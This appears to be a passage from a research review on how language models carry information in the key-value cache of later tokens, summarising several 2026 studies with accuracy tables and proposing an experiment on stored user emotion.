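To separate the effects of text and stored information, a researcher has to change one without the other. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) edited a model's activation once, just before it wrote a number. The model still wrote 1 as the first digit, but the number became 15 instead of 17. The visible text was identical when the model chose the second digit, so the difference came from the cache. Restoring the original values in any one of three parts of the cache brought back 17, but transferring any one edited part to an unedited run wasn't enough to produce 15. The edit was in layer 29, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so it could change the cache only in layers 30 to 35. This clearly shows stored information affecting output, but only over a distance of one token.

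*MEMENTO* (2026) covers longer stretches. It trains models to summarise each block of their reasoning and then hides the block from later tokens. The model computes the keys and values for each summary while it can still read the block. Recomputing them without the block, with the summary's words unchanged, lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. The original keys and values therefore contained useful information that the summary's words did not.

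Researchers can also remove the source and test whether later tokens still carry its content. DeLise and Cromelin gave models a secret code followed by filler text and kept only the latest 512 tokens in the cache. Shortly after the code's own entry had left the cache, Mistral 7B still chose the right code from four candidates 97% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 82% and Qwen2.5 0.5B only 32%. When the researchers recomputed the last 512 tokens from their text alone, which no longer included the code, accuracy was near the 25% expected by chance. Later tokens had therefore stored the code in Mistral and Llama, but barely at all in Qwen.

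Some tokens may not have carried the code. In a version with a longer introduction, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 56% when the window moved eight tokens further on, which suggests that much of the information was in the few tokens straight after the code. Mistral still scored 89% at the later position, so in that model the information was also available further on.

In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval from the source with retrieval from later tokens. They gave models a series of linked facts, including updates that replaced earlier ones, and asked 600 questions about the original facts. In one condition, they hid the old records but kept the rest of the cache. In another, they also recomputed the later tokens' keys and values without access to those records, leaving every token in its original position.

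| Model | Everything visible | Old records hidden | Hidden, and later tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

Most correct answers stayed correct when the source was removed, but many did not when later tokens also lost the information they had stored about it. Stored information can also lower accuracy. On questions about the updated facts, recomputation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 86.3% to 93.7%, apparently because the later tokens no longer carried the outdated facts.

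Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found an even stronger dependence on later tokens. When a decision depended on one field in a prompt, that field's own keys and values accounted for less than 1% of the decision, because later tokens already contained the conclusion. Editing only the field's cache entry had no effect when the model answered immediately, but it corrected the decision when the model reasoned in writing first. A model may therefore rely on stored conclusions when it answers immediately but return to the source when it reasons first.

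These results show that models store information beyond its original position, but the results cover only codes, facts and reasoning. Emotions and personas may work differently. The same method could test this, for example by measuring how well a probe detects the user's emotion at token 300 of a reply under three conditions.

| Condition | What the model can still use |
|---|---|
| Everything visible | The user's message, the reply's text and anything stored with it |
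| User's message hidden from token 300, cache kept | The reply's text and anything stored with it |
| Whole reply recomputed without the user's message | The reply's text only |

A drop from the first condition to the second would mean the model had been reading the user's message directly. A drop from the second to the third would mean the reply's tokens had stored the emotion. Any accuracy left in the third would come from the text. Hiding a neutral passage of the same length would control for the disruption that hiding text causes.

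The researcher could then sample new continuations in each condition to test whether the stored emotion changes what the model writes. To look for a plateau, she would repeat the measurement at every token, since information can stay unchanged in the cache while the signal in the current activation comes and goes. The same comparison would be useful for studying the regimes that researchers find in reasoning with switching models, which might reflect a long passage of checking in the text rather than a state the language model carries through it.
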